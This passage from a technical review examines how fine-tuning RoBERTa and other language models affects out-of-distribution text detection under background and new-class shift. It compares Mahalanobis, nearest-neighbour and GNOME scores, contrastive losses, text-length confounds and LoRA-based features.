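Geometric measurements show how far a classifier has collapsed, but not how well a detector works on it. Comparing the same detector's performance on the same model before and after fine-tuning is a more direct test. Uppaal and colleagues made this comparison for nine pairs of familiar and unfamiliar data. Fine-tuning made the unfamiliar texts harder to detect in all eight pairs where they came from another dataset, but easier to detect in the one pair where they came from unseen classes of the same dataset.

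The model was RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million parameters. Uppaal and colleagues trained all its layers for ten epochs (passes through the familiar data), with three different objectives:

- **Cross-entropy** is the usual classification loss, which rewards a high probability for the correct class.
- **Task-adaptive pretraining** first spends three epochs on predicting missing words in the familiar texts, without labels, and then switches to cross-entropy.
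- **Supervised contrastive training** adds a term to cross-entropy that pulls together the vectors of texts with the same label and pushes apart those of texts with different labels. Of the three objectives, it aims most directly at tight class clusters.

Labels affected the pretrained detector only through the class means. The table shows FPR95 for the Mahalanobis score, so lower is better.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Pretrained | Cross-entropy | Task-adaptive | Contrastive |
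|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 | 0% | 8.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% |
| 20 Newsgroups | MultiNLI | 0% | 16.6% | 17.5% | 15.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups | RTE | 0% | 28.5% | 35.2% | 24.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups | IMDB | 1.2% | 20.6% | 15.9% | 15.0% |
| 20 Newsgroups | Multi30K (image captions) | 0% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 20.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | NewsCategory | 0% | 23.4% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups | CLINC150, out-of-scope | 0% | 18.9% | 21.3% | 23.0% |
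| IMDB | SST-2 | 0.4% | 61.8% | 68.3% | 80.0% |
| NewsCategory, known topics | NewsCategory, unseen topics | 93.9% | 47.9% | 50.2% | 46.5% |

The first seven rows show cross-task shift, the eighth shows background shift and the last shows new-class shift. Fine-tuning hurt detection most under background shift, where the labels still apply to the unfamiliar texts. One would expect this if training on sentiment labels discards or obscures information unrelated to sentiment.

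On unseen NewsCategory topics, the pretrained model's AUROC was 0.550, barely above chance. The main results table gives 0.877 after cross-entropy training, but that row is identical to the supervised contrastive row in all eight values. The version Uppaal and colleagues published in conference proceedings contains the same duplicate. Their epoch-by-epoch results suggest that the numbers belong to the contrastive run and that the correct AUROC for cross-entropy is 0.887. The last row of the table above uses those results. The error doesn't affect the reversal, since all three objectives beat the pretrained model by a wide margin.

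The size of the reversal depends on the score. With nearest neighbours, the AUROC on unseen topics rose from 0.816 to 0.924 after fine-tuning, about a third of the gain with the Mahalanobis score. Much of the Mahalanobis score's larger gain therefore comes from its poor performance on pretrained features in this test. Ren and colleagues found a similar weakness on CLINC150, where the relative Mahalanobis score corrected most of it. Under background shift, the Mahalanobis score did better than nearest neighbours on pretrained features, accepting 0.4% of SST-2 reviews compared with 21.0%. Neither score worked well on both tasks with the pretrained model.

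Podolskiy and colleagues tested the Mahalanobis score on unseen intents and recommended fine-tuning the model first. Uppaal and colleagues would also expect fine-tuning to help in that setting, so their advice conflicts less than it seems to.

### Ten epochs of fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues also ran the detectors after every epoch. With task-adaptive pretraining on 20 Newsgroups, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on RTE fell from 0.955 after one epoch to 0.919 after ten. They recommend early stopping, which means ending training before the classifier reaches its best accuracy. How useful this is varies a great deal between their two main examples:

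| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Objective | FPR95, 1 epoch | FPR95, 10 epochs | Accuracy, 1 epoch | Accuracy, 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | Cross-entropy | 22.1% | 28.5% | 79.1% | 85.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | Task-adaptive | 23.9% | 35.2% | 80.7% | 86.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups, RTE | Contrastive | 18.0% | 24.8% | 76.3% | 86.2% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | Cross-entropy | 25.4% | 61.8% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
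| IMDB, SST-2 | Task-adaptive | 16.6% | 68.3% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| IMDB, SST-2 | Contrastive | 38.1% | 80.0% | 92.8% | 93.8% |

Early stopping is worthwhile for the IMDB classifier, since ending after one epoch lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point and cuts FPR95 by more than half. It is a poor tradeoff for the newsgroup classifier, which loses 5 to 10 points of accuracy while its FPR95 falls by only 6 to 11 points. For that classifier, 68% to 78% of the final damage to detection had already happened by the end of the first epoch. One epoch on 20 Newsgroups is about 2,800 weight updates, so measurements within it might show a better stopping point.

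In both examples, detection was far worse after just one epoch of fine-tuning than with the pretrained model. This fits the analysis by Kumar and colleagues, in which stopping early does not prevent feature distortion.

Detecting unseen classes also took little training. With cross-entropy on NewsCategory, the nearest-neighbour AUROC rose from 0.816 to 0.927 in the first epoch, peaked at 0.934 in the third and ended at 0.924. The Mahalanobis score improved for longer, with its AUROC rising from 0.829 after one epoch to 0.887 after ten. A short fine-tuning run with the nearest-neighbour score might be a decent compromise for detecting both kinds of shift, but Uppaal and colleagues did not test this. None of their classifiers was tested on both unseen classes from its own dataset and texts from another one, so the trade-off they report comes from comparing classifiers trained on different data.

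Softmax confidence followed a different trend from the distance scores. In the IMDB test with cross-entropy, its AUROC rose from 0.699 after one epoch to 0.781 after ten, while the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score fell from 0.951 to 0.893. Confidence was still the weaker detector after ten epochs, but someone who monitored only confidence would have concluded that longer training improves detection.

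Linear probing avoids the damage because it does not change the hidden states, but Uppaal and colleagues judged it too inaccurate for practical use. On 20 Newsgroups, a probe on the model after task-adaptive pretraining reached about 61% accuracy after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

This may understate what the frozen features can do. Uppaal and colleagues list only one learning rate, 0.00001, which suits full fine-tuning but would be very low for a single linear layer. The first-token vector may also be a bad choice for a frozen RoBERTa. In *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*, Xu and colleagues found that BERT's first-token vectors generally worked better than RoBERTa's for detection. They suspect this is because BERT's pretraining, unlike RoBERTa's, includes a task that trains this token. A probe on averaged token vectors,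 with a higher learning rate, would be a fairer test.

### Angles between and within classes

Uppaal and colleagues measured how fine-tuning rearranges the vectors of familiar texts. On 20 Newsgroups, one epoch of cross-entropy training increased the average angle between two class means from 1.5 to 91 degrees, and the average angle between a text's vector and its own class mean from 4.3 to 19.6 degrees.

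So the classes contracted only relative to the angle between them. Before fine-tuning, all the vectors pointed in nearly the same direction, and the spread within a class was almost three times the angle between classes. Fine-tuning increased both, but it increased the angle between classes much more, and the spread within a class was then about a fifth of that angle.

Each dataset forms its own cluster before fine-tuning, which helps explain why pretrained vectors are good for detection with the Mahalanobis score. The narrow cone they lie in does not explain it, because the score subtracts the means and so ignores whatever all vectors have in common.

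Assuming again that the vectors are equally long, one can convert these angles into the same rough ratio of scatter within classes to scatter between them. One can then compare the results with the intent classifiers that Podolskiy and colleagues trained, which had ratios between 0.04 and 0.11. Full collapse would give a ratio of zero. The table shows FPR95 for the Mahalanobis score, measured on RTE for the newsgroup classifier and on SST-2 for the IMDB classifiers.

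| Familiar data and training | Angle between class means | Angle to own class mean | Estimated ratio | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups, pretrained | 1.5° | 4.3° | 17 | 0% |
| Cross-entropy, 1 epoch | 89.8° | 24.3° | 0.22 | 22.1% |
| Cross-entropy, 10 epochs | 92.2° | 14.3° | 0.07 | 28.5% |
| IMDB, pretrained | 0.6° | 6.1° | 370 | 0.4% |
| Cross-entropy, 1 epoch | 87.0° | 21.8° | 0.34 | 25.4% |
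| Cross-entropy, 10 epochs | 130.3° | 14.3° | 0.08 | 61.8% |
| Contrastive, 1 epoch | 135.6° | 19.2° | 0.14 | 38.1% |
| Contrastive, 10 epochs | 167.6° | 4.2° | 0.005 | 80.0% |

The angles for the newsgroup classifier after one epoch come from the epoch-by-epoch results. The separate geometry table gives different angles, 91 and 19.6 degrees, for a model with the same 79.1% accuracy, and Uppaal and colleagues do not explain the difference. The geometry table's angles would give a ratio of 0.13. With either set of angles, the classifier was far from full collapse after one epoch, when most of the damage to detection had already occurred. Late-stage collapse can therefore explain only the smaller part of the damage in this case.

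Collapse could have had a larger effect on the IMDB classifiers, because more than half of their decline in detection came after the first epoch, while the clusters were tightening. The contrastive model came closest to collapse of all the models in the study, with its two class means 168 degrees apart out of a possible 180, and it was the worst at detecting SST-2 reviews. After ten epochs, the objectives with lower ratios had higher FPR95. Cross-entropy had a ratio of 0.08 and an FPR95 of 62%, task-adaptive pretraining had 0.03 and 68%, and contrastive training had 0.005 and 80%.

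This pattern comes from only three models, and the newsgroup classifiers do not repeat it. Those trained with cross-entropy and with task-adaptive pretraining both ended with a ratio of about 0.07, but their FPR95 values on RTE were 28.5% and 35.2%. Longer training may also have removed general information from the hidden states while tightening the clusters, so the IMDB results can't separate neural collapse from representational collapse.

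The same kind of tightening accompanied better detection of unseen classes. On NewsCategory, the ratio fell from about 0.7 after one epoch of cross-entropy training to about 0.2 after ten, while the Mahalanobis score's AUROC rose.

Uppaal and colleagues explain the loss on other datasets by suggesting that a fine-tuned model only partly assigns an unfamiliar text to a known class, which leaves the text's vector between the most similar class clusters. This explanation is incomplete, because a distance score should detect a vector in an empty gap. Input A in the three-class example had such a vector, and the Mahalanobis score flagged it easily.

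However, the gap between the clusters may also contain familiar texts. The newsgroup classifier misclassifies about 14% of familiar test posts, and the IMDB classifier about 6% of familiar test reviews. If many of these texts lie between the clusters, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar texts must also accept much of the gap. The nearest-neighbour results on SST-2 are consistent with this. After ten epochs of cross-entropy, FPR95 was 74%, but AUROC was still 0.865. Most SST-2 reviews were thus further from the familiar training reviews than a typical IMDB test review was, but still within the distance that includes 95% of IMDB test reviews.

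Averages can hide this problem. Uppaal and colleagues also measured how much larger the angle to the closest class mean is, on average, for unfamiliar texts than for familiar ones. In the IMDB test, this difference grew from 8.4 to 15.8 degrees between the first and tenth epochs of cross-entropy training. Yet the nearest-neighbour score, which also depends only on angles, got worse, with FPR95 rising from 43% to 74%. Perhaps a minority of SST-2 reviews moved far away and raised the average while the rest stayed within the familiar range.

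Comparing two layers in the same fine-tuned models gives further evidence that the pull towards the labels is involved. Uppaal and colleagues normally used the input to the extra fully connected layer in RoBERTa's classification head, whereas theories of neural collapse describe its output. When they used the output, which is one step closer to the labels, the model was worse at recognising text from other sources. FPR95 for cross-entropy rose by 7 to 9 points on all seven datasets paired with 20 Newsgroups, and by 12 points on IMDB against SST-2. The model was no worse at recognising new classes, since the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score for unseen NewsCategory topics was 0.887 with either the input or the output.

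### Is "near perfect" justified?

The study's title calls pretrained language models "near perfect" at detecting text from other domains. The zeros in the results table support that claim for these pairs, but the pairs are easy to tell apart.

One reason is length. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports average lengths of 289 tokens for 20 Newsgroups, 48 for RTE and 13 for Multi30K. Newsgroup posts also tend to contain e-mail headers, signatures and quoted replies, unless someone has removed them.

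Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested the same pairs in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, and their results show how well length alone could separate familiar from unfamiliar texts. They scored each text by its likelihood under Llama-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and treated unlikely texts as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 0.008 for SST-2 and 0.063 for RTE, which means that unfamiliar texts were almost always rated more likely than familiar ones. They attribute this to length, since a text's likelihood is a product of one probability per token and shrinks as the text gets longer. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.992 for SST-2 and 0.937 for RTE, simply by treating shorter texts as unfamiliar.

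Length cannot fully explain the pretrained model's success. IMDB reviews are not much shorter than newsgroup posts, yet the pretrained Mahalanobis score separated the two with an AUROC of 0.990. But this was the only one of the seven newsgroup pairs where FPR95 was above zero. The background-shift test doesn't show how much length contributes, because length separates most of its texts too.

The seven newsgroup pairs also share one familiar dataset and one model, so their results are closer to one confirmation than to seven independent ones. If something about newsgroup posts makes them stand out in RoBERTa's vectors, it improves all seven results.

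Most of the results come from single training runs. Uppaal and colleagues report averages over three runs for two of the pairs, but these match the main results in every digit, so they don't show how much results vary between runs. A better indication comes from another set of contrastive models, which they trained to study the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly contrastive training separates similar texts. At the temperature they chose for 20 Newsgroups, FPR95 on RTE was 34.9%, compared with 24.8% in the main results. The ranking of the three objectives on RTE is therefore unreliable, but such variation is much too small to explain the difference between 0% and any of these values.

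Fine-tuning also harmed detection less with a contrastive objective by Zhou, Liu and Chen, which Uppaal and colleagues included for comparison. With the Mahalanobis score and 20 Newsgroups as familiar data, the fine-tuned model's FPR95 was 1.5% on SST-2 and 0.5% on both Multi30K and CLINC150, close to the pretrained model's. On RTE and NewsCategory, however, it was 31.2% and 38.3%. A fine-tuned model can apparently keep enough information to distinguish very short texts from newsgroup posts but still miss longer ones.

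### Frozen models in other studies

Xu and colleagues applied distance-based detection directly to a pretrained language model two years before Uppaal and colleagues, who state that they were, to their knowledge, the first to do so. Xu and colleagues ran their all-layer detector on a frozen RoBERTa and found the same contrast between the two kinds of shift. The AUROC was 0.998 with SST film reviews as the familiar data and four other datasets as the unfamiliar data, but 0.786 on CLINC150's out-of-scope requests.

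Their results also show that good detection with a frozen model depends on how one uses its vectors. When they fed the vectors of one layer directly to a one-class support vector machine, the best RoBERTa layer reached an AUROC of only 0.898 on the film reviews and 0.599 on CLINC150. Replacing the Mahalanobis distances with Euclidean ones made little difference on the film reviews (0.995) but lowered the AUROC on CLINC150 to 0.569.

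Xu and colleagues then updated the models' weights without task labels. They trained BERT to predict missing words in the familiar texts and to tell those texts apart from sentences in Wikipedia and books. Together, these steps raised BERT's AUROC from 0.933 to 0.981 on the film reviews and from 0.767 to 0.821 on CLINC150. RoBERTa's AUROC rose to 0.844 on CLINC150 and stayed near 1 on the film reviews. Changing the weights therefore does not by itself make text from other sources harder to detect. This suggests that the losses Uppaal and colleagues found are more likely due to training on the task's labels, although they used different models and familiar datasets.

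Chen and colleagues independently compared the two kinds of shift in 2023 and also concluded that no existing method handled both well. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues copied the results of Uppaal and colleagues into their table, so it is not a replication. They did rerun the method of Podolskiy and colleagues, with fine-tuning on labels, and obtained an AUROC of 0.982 on CLINC150, compared with 0.917 for the best method without labels in their comparison. This independently supports the benefit of fine-tuning for new classes.

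Newer and larger frozen models have narrowed that gap without closing it. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, applied the label-free Mahalanobis score to averaged token vectors from BERT and from three sizes of Qwen3, a family of next-token models:

| Frozen model | CLINC150, AUROC | SST against other datasets, AUROC |
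|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.965 |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.856 | 0.939 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | 0.867 | 0.934 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 0.903 | 0.951 |

A larger model clearly helped with out-of-scope requests. It did not help in the same way with texts from other datasets, where the much older BERT did best. Barkley and colleagues write that strong frozen models rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. On CLINC150, however, the only fine-tuned methods they compare against are those of Xu and colleagues, which use no class labels. The RoBERTa classifier trained with class labels that Zhang, Xiao and colleagues reran does much better than the largest Qwen3 model, despite having about a thirtieth as many parameters.

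In large language models, by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on familiar data can improve detection, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). Research on images also gives reason not to generalise from one model. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz found in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* that the performance of Mahalanobis scores can change substantially with the pretraining data and the fine-tuning method.

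Even without fine-tuning, a change of source is sometimes hard to detect. *AP-OOD* (2026) tested Pythia-160M, a small next-token model, using its pretraining corpus, the Pile, as the familiar data. The Mahalanobis score detected Twitter posts with an AUROC of 0.979, but clinical texts with only 0.757, and it did worse than chance on posts from the forum 4chan, at 0.353. The average over five sources was 0.678. The Pile mixes many kinds of text, whereas 20 Newsgroups and IMDB each come from a single source. A narrow dataset can form its own cluster in a pretrained model's representation space, but a broad one may cover so much of that space that texts from a new source fall inside it.

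## Attempts to keep pretrained information while fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on labels often makes text from a new source harder to detect, but comparing a model before and after fine-tuning does not show why. One explanation is that fine-tuning removes general information the detector needs. If so, training methods that preserve this information should restore detection. Chen and colleagues tested this prediction on RoBERTa-base, the same model Uppaal and colleagues used.

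They assembled eight tests. For background shift, they paired SST-2 with IMDB, and a set of tweets with the Wikipedia comments in Jigsaw, both labeled for toxicity. Each dataset served once as the familiar data and once as the unfamiliar data. For new-class shift, they used two news datasets and two sets of assistant requests, each with its own unseen classes or out-of-scope requests. The table shows FPR95 for the Mahalanobis score, averaged over five training runs.

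| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Average tokens, familiar / unfamiliar | Pretrained | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 19 / 230 | 0.01% | 91.3% |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 230 / 19 | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Twitter | Jigsaw | 17 / 68 | 44.4% | 88.5% |
| Jigsaw | Twitter | 68 / 17 | 73.7% | 96.3% |
| NewsCategory | unseen topics | 30 / 29 | 90.1% | 58.2% |
| AGNews | unseen topics | 23 / 21 | 87.6% | 64.1% |
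| ROSTD | out-of-scope | 7 / 7 | 31.3% | 1.1% |
| CLINC150 | out-of-scope | 8 / 9 | 73.3% | 12.3% |

Fine-tuning hurt detection in all four background-shift tests, raising the average FPR95 from 29.9% to 81.0%, but helped in all four new-class tests, lowering it from 70.7% to 33.9%. The nearest-neighbour score gave almost the same averages, so the reversal does not depend on the Mahalanobis score. FPR95 rose most for the SST-2 classifier, from almost zero to 91%. The Jigsaw classifier had the highest FPR95 after fine-tuning, at 96% (random guessing would give 95%). However, its detector had already accepted 74% of tweets before fine-tuning.

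### Probes for sentence length and word order

To find out what the vectors lose, Chen and colleagues saved the SST-2 classifier at several points during fine-tuning. They trained two probes on each saved version, one to predict sentence length and the other to predict whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. Neither property indicates whether a film review is positive, so sentiment classification doesn't require either.

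As fine-tuning progressed, the classifier became more accurate on film reviews, but both probes became less accurate and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell. Chen and colleagues report similar trends for their other background-shift datasets.

The probes support the explanation, but only by correlation. Anything else that changes steadily during fine-tuning, such as the tightness of the class clusters, would also correlate with detection. In addition, length separates SST-2 from IMDB very well, so losing the information that the length probe measures would harm detection more in this test than in one where both sources have texts of similar length. The word-order probe avoids that objection, but a detector has no obvious need to notice swapped words to recognise a long film review.

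### Three ways to limit forgetting

Changing how the model trains is a stronger test than watching it train. Chen and colleagues tried three methods:

- **RecAdam** is an optimizer from *Recall and Learn* (2020). It treats remembering the pretraining as a second task alongside the new one, and pulls the weights towards their pretrained values.
- **A faster head** gives the final linear layer ten times the learning rate of the other layers. The final layer then fits the labels sooner, which leaves less reason for the hidden states to change.
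- **Linear probing before fine-tuning** trains the final layer on frozen features first and only then updates the whole network. Kumar and colleagues' analysis of feature distortion suggested this order.

The table shows average FPR95 for the Mahalanobis score.

| Features | Background shift | New-class shift |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| Fine-tuned with RecAdam | 78.4% | 33.1% |
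| Fine-tuned with a faster head | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 60.3% | 41.6% |

All three methods helped under background shift, as the explanation predicts, but RecAdam recovered only 5% of the lost performance and the faster head 9%. Linear probing before fine-tuning recovered about 41% but worsened detection of new classes.

Lost information could explain these results, but so could other causes. Linear probing before fine-tuning gave results between those of the pretrained and fine-tuned features on both kinds of shift, as expected if the network had changed less. Changing the network less would restore some detection whether the harm came from lost information, tighter clusters or something else. Chen and colleagues report no probe accuracies for the three modified models, so their results don't show whether the method that restored the most detection also preserved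 the most general information.

### The margin-based contrastive loss

A different training objective restored more detection than any of these methods, even though it aims to make the class clusters tighter. Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, add a term to the usual cross-entropy loss. It penalises each pair of texts in a training batch according to the distance between their vectors h_i and h_j:

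Same class: ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Different classes: max(0, ξ − ‖h_i − h_j‖²)

The margin ξ is the largest squared distance between any two texts of the same class in the batch. Suppose the vectors lie on a line, with one class at 0 and 2 and another at 3 and 4. The squared distances within the classes are 4 and 1, so ξ is 4. Of the four pairs from different classes, only the pair at 2 and 3 has a squared distance below ξ. That distance is 1, so the penalty is 4 − 1 = 3. The margin shrinks as the clusters tighten, so it does not need to be tuned, which would have to be done without unfamiliar examples.

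The same-class penalty pushes towards NC1 more directly than cross-entropy does. In Chen and colleagues' tests, this loss lowered average FPR95 under background shift from 81.0% to 51.7%, while FPR95 for new classes rose from 33.9% to 37.6%. The improvement under background shift suggests that tight clusters are not harmful in themselves.

Most of the improvement came from the two film-review datasets. With SST-2 as the familiar data, FPR95 fell from 91.3% to 32.6%, and with IMDB it fell from 47.8% to 4.7%. With Twitter it fell only to 72.5%, and with Jigsaw it did not improve.

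Supervised contrastive training, which also pulls each class together, left average FPR95 under background shift at 82.6%. Zhou and colleagues want the classes as far apart as possible, and they point out that this method's gradients become very small once the classes are far enough apart. The margin-based loss also worked well with cosine distance, which supervised contrastive training uses, so the choice of distance doesn't explain the difference between the two methods' results.

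Another possible reason is that the same-class penalty applies to scatter in every direction, while NC1 measures only scatter along the directions that separate the classes. If the network learns to suppress variation in the other directions for familiar texts but not for unfamiliar ones, unfamiliar texts will stand out in those directions. Neither study measured whether this happens.

Zhou and colleagues designed the loss for cross-task shift and did not test it on background shift, because a classifier can still label texts with background shift. With RoBERTa-large and four familiar datasets, the loss reduced average FPR95 from 7.3% to 1.7% and hardly changed the classifiers' accuracy. It barely improved the detection of new classes. When they held back one class of 20 Newsgroups at a time, the AUROC rose only from 0.772 to 0.785.

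Chen and colleagues obtained a much weaker cross-task result. With SST-2 as the familiar data, their FPR95 fell from 48.8% to 29.4%, while Zhou and colleagues' fell from 18.3% to 0.6%. Model size is unlikely to explain the difference, since Zhou and colleagues also averaged 2.0% with RoBERTa-base. But Zhou and colleagues trained on a version of SST-2 with 67,349 examples, almost ten times the 6,920 in Chen and colleagues' version. They also estimated the class means and covariance from held-out texts, which gives a more realistic estimate of the spread.

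### GNOME and other detectors that keep a frozen model

Instead of preserving general information inside the fine-tuned model, one can keep the pretrained model as well. Chen and colleagues' GNOME score runs every text through both models and computes a Mahalanobis score in each, M_pre and M_ft. It then standardises the two scores and averages them:

GNOME = ½ [(M_pre − μ_pre)/σ_pre + (M_ft − μ_ft)/σ_ft]

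Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each score over held-out familiar texts.

Suppose that familiar texts have an average pretrained score of 800 with a standard deviation of 50, and an average fine-tuned score of 1,000 with a standard deviation of 400. A text from a new source has a pretrained score of 1,050 and a fine-tuned score of 1,000. Its standardised scores are 5 and 0, so its GNOME score is 2.5. A text from a new class has a pretrained score of 800 and a fine-tuned score of 3,000. Its standardised scores are 0 and 5, which give the same GNOME score. If the two scores are independent and normally distributed for familiar texts, the 95% threshold is about 1.16, and the detector flags both texts.

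Averaging the raw scores would give 1,025 for the first text and 1,900 for the second. The threshold would then be about 1,230, and the detector would miss the text from the new source because the fine-tuned score varies much more than the pretrained one.

Chen and colleagues found this kind of imbalance in practice. Without the standardisation, average FPR95 improved from 36.1% to 33.3% for new classes but worsened from 36.9% to 44.0% under background shift. They attribute the problem to fluctuations in vector length, but the Mahalanobis score stays the same if all vectors grow by the same factor. A likelier cause is that familiar texts outside the training set vary more than the training texts in directions that fine-tuning has nearly flattened, which spreads out their fine-tuned scores.

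GNOME's FPR95 averaged 36.5% over all eight tests, the lowest of the 13 methods compared, followed by 44.6% for the Mahalanobis score with the margin-based loss. But GNOME did somewhat worse than pretrained features under background shift, and somewhat worse than fine-tuned features under new-class shift. Averaging dilutes evidence that appears in only one of the two scores. In the example, a text that is 2 standard deviations above average on one score and exactly average on the other would exceed the first score's own threshold of about 1.6, but its GNOME score is only 1.0, so the detector would accept it.

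Under cross-task shift, where both the source and the classes change, combining the pretrained and fine-tuned scores can work better than using either alone. With SST-2 as the familiar data, GNOME's FPR95 was 26.0%, compared with 35.8% for the pretrained score and 48.8% for the fine-tuned one.

GNOME requires a second forward pass for every text. The extra computation does not explain the improvement, since summing the Mahalanobis scores of two separately fine-tuned models gave an average FPR95 of 56.1%, and summing five gave 55.4%. A detector that uses only pretrained features also needs the second pass, because the fine-tuned classifier still has to run, so the fairest comparison is with a well-designed pretrained detector. With vectors averaged over the tokens of the first and last layers, the pretrained score alone gave 41.8%, and GNOME gave 35.9%.

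Zhang, Xiao and colleagues also combine a pretrained and a fine-tuned model, but they compare the likelihoods that the two models give the text. Rashwan, Zawbaa and colleagues (2025), in *DROID*, apply a related idea to unseen intents. They train a small classifier on the labels while keeping two sentence encoders frozen, so this training cannot remove information from the encoders. One is a general encoder, and the other is a transformer that they first adapt to assistant requests without labels, by training it to give a damaged sentence the same vector as the intact one.

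On Banking77, with a quarter of the intents known, this adaptation raised the F1 score for unknown requests from 89.8% to 95.6%. F1 combines the share of flagged requests that are unknown with the share of unknown requests that the detector flags. The average F1 for the known intents rose more, from 65.6% to 90.8%. A model can therefore get better at recognising new classes without updating its encoders on task labels.

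DROID also outperformed a dozen other detectors, but that comparison is weaker evidence about frozen encoders because Rashwan and colleagues train the classifier on artificial outliers and unrelated questions, which most of the other methods do not use. They did not test background shift.

### Text length as a competing explanation

In Chen and colleagues' tests, familiar and unfamiliar texts differ much in length only under background shift. If fine-tuning removed only information about length, detection could therefore fail in only the four background-shift tests. Consistent with this, detection before fine-tuning was nearly perfect for the film reviews, where average lengths differ by a factor of twelve, and much weaker for the toxicity datasets, where they differ by a factor of four.

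Length can affect the vectors. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (2023) lengthened texts in a way that should not change their meaning, but their vectors changed anyway. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that variety of content matters more than length itself. In its experiments, the vectors of long texts bunched together mainly when the texts combined sentences with different meanings. Averaging over tokens contributes to this effect, but Chen and colleagues' main results use first-token vectors, so averaging cannot explain those results.

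A direct test would cut the IMDB reviews to the length of SST-2 reviews and repeat the comparison. Until someone does that, the toxicity datasets are the best available check. Fine-tuning seriously harmed detection on those datasets too, even though length is a weaker cue there, so length is less likely to explain the whole effect. But a fourfold difference in length is still large, and none of the background-shift tests uses texts of matched length.

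### Differences between pretrained models

Chen and colleagues repeated their tests with BERT-base and RoBERTa-large. The table shows average FPR95 for GNOME and for the Mahalanobis score on pretrained and fine-tuned features.

| Model | Background, pretrained | Background, fine-tuned | Background, GNOME | New class, pretrained | New class, fine-tuned | New class, GNOME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
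| BERT-base | 60.6% | 85.1% | 65.4% | 75.0% | 33.1% | 36.6% |
| RoBERTa-base | 29.9% | 81.0% | 36.9% | 70.7% | 33.9% | 36.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 58.7% | 83.3% | 54.1% | 83.6% | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The trade-off appears in all three models, but the damage under background shift is only about half as large in BERT-base and RoBERTa-large as in RoBERTa-base. RoBERTa-base is far ahead before fine-tuning, but all three models perform almost equally badly afterward. This fits the idea that fine-tuning removes useful information, because a model that starts with less of it would lose less.

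The most striking numbers depend on the choice of RoBERTa-base. Over all eight tests, that model had a lower FPR95 before fine-tuning (50.3%) than after (57.4%). BERT-base and RoBERTa-large had a higher FPR95 before fine-tuning (67.8% and 71.2%) than after (about 59% for both). Someone who tested only these two models might conclude that fine-tuning improves detection overall.

Chen and colleagues attribute RoBERTa-base's advantage over BERT-base to its more varied pretraining data. That cannot explain why RoBERTa-large, which was pretrained on the same data, did about as badly as BERT-base. RoBERTa's first-token vector is not trained directly, but that would not explain the results either, since BERT-base also did badly and its first-token vector is trained directly.

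Zhou and colleagues found that larger models detected unfamiliar text better. But they tested only fine-tuned models on cross-task shift, so their finding doesn't conflict with the weak results of the frozen RoBERTa-large.

### Parameter-efficient fine-tuning

Large models are often fine-tuned with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and adds a small trainable correction. The layer's output changes from Wx to Wx + BAx, where A and B are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. The pretrained weights stay intact, but the correction changes the hidden states. LoRA makes a detector like GNOME easier to run. Switching off the correction restores the pretrained model, so the pretrained and fine-tuned passes can share one copy of the large weights.

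*Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (Cho, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and two similar methods, adapters and prefix-tuning, on six next-token models. Adapters are small trainable modules inserted into the layers, while prefix-tuning adds trainable vectors in front of the text. The detector used the energy score, log Σ exp(z_k), which is high when the classifier's logits z_k are large.

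With GPT-J, the largest model, LoRA detected held-back banking intents with an AUROC of 0.947 to 0.958, depending on the number of trainable weights, compared with 0.937 for full fine-tuning. On CLINC150's out-of-scope requests, the two methods were about equal, at 0.978 to 0.985 for LoRA and 0.984 for full fine-tuning.

Differences this small may come from the training settings. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on classifying prompts as safe or unsafe. Changing only the learning rate raised LoRA's accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. With tuned learning rates, LoRA reached 84.5% and full fine-tuning 84.1%. The study did not measure detection, but its results suggest that someone building a detector can use LoRA without losing accuracy.

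Cho and colleagues chose the energy score because distances between hidden states worked less well in these models. With the smallest GPT-2 and LoRA, the AUROC on CLINC150 was 0.958 for the energy score and 0.776 for the Mahalanobis score. With GPT-J, the gap nearly disappeared (0.985 against 0.979). They suspect that the last token's vector is better suited to predicting the next word than to representing a whole sentence.

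In *Beyond fine-tuning*, Salimbeni, Craighero and colleagues (2024) got better vectors from LoRA itself. They trained Llama-2-7B on medical exam questions and used questions from another collection as the unfamiliar texts. For each text, they took the intermediate result Ax from every layer, averaged it over the tokens and joined the averages into one vector. The table shows AUROC for the Mahalanobis score.

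| Unfamiliar questions | Last layer | LoRA vectors from all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 0.428 | 0.814 |
| Anatomy | 0.312 | 0.733 |
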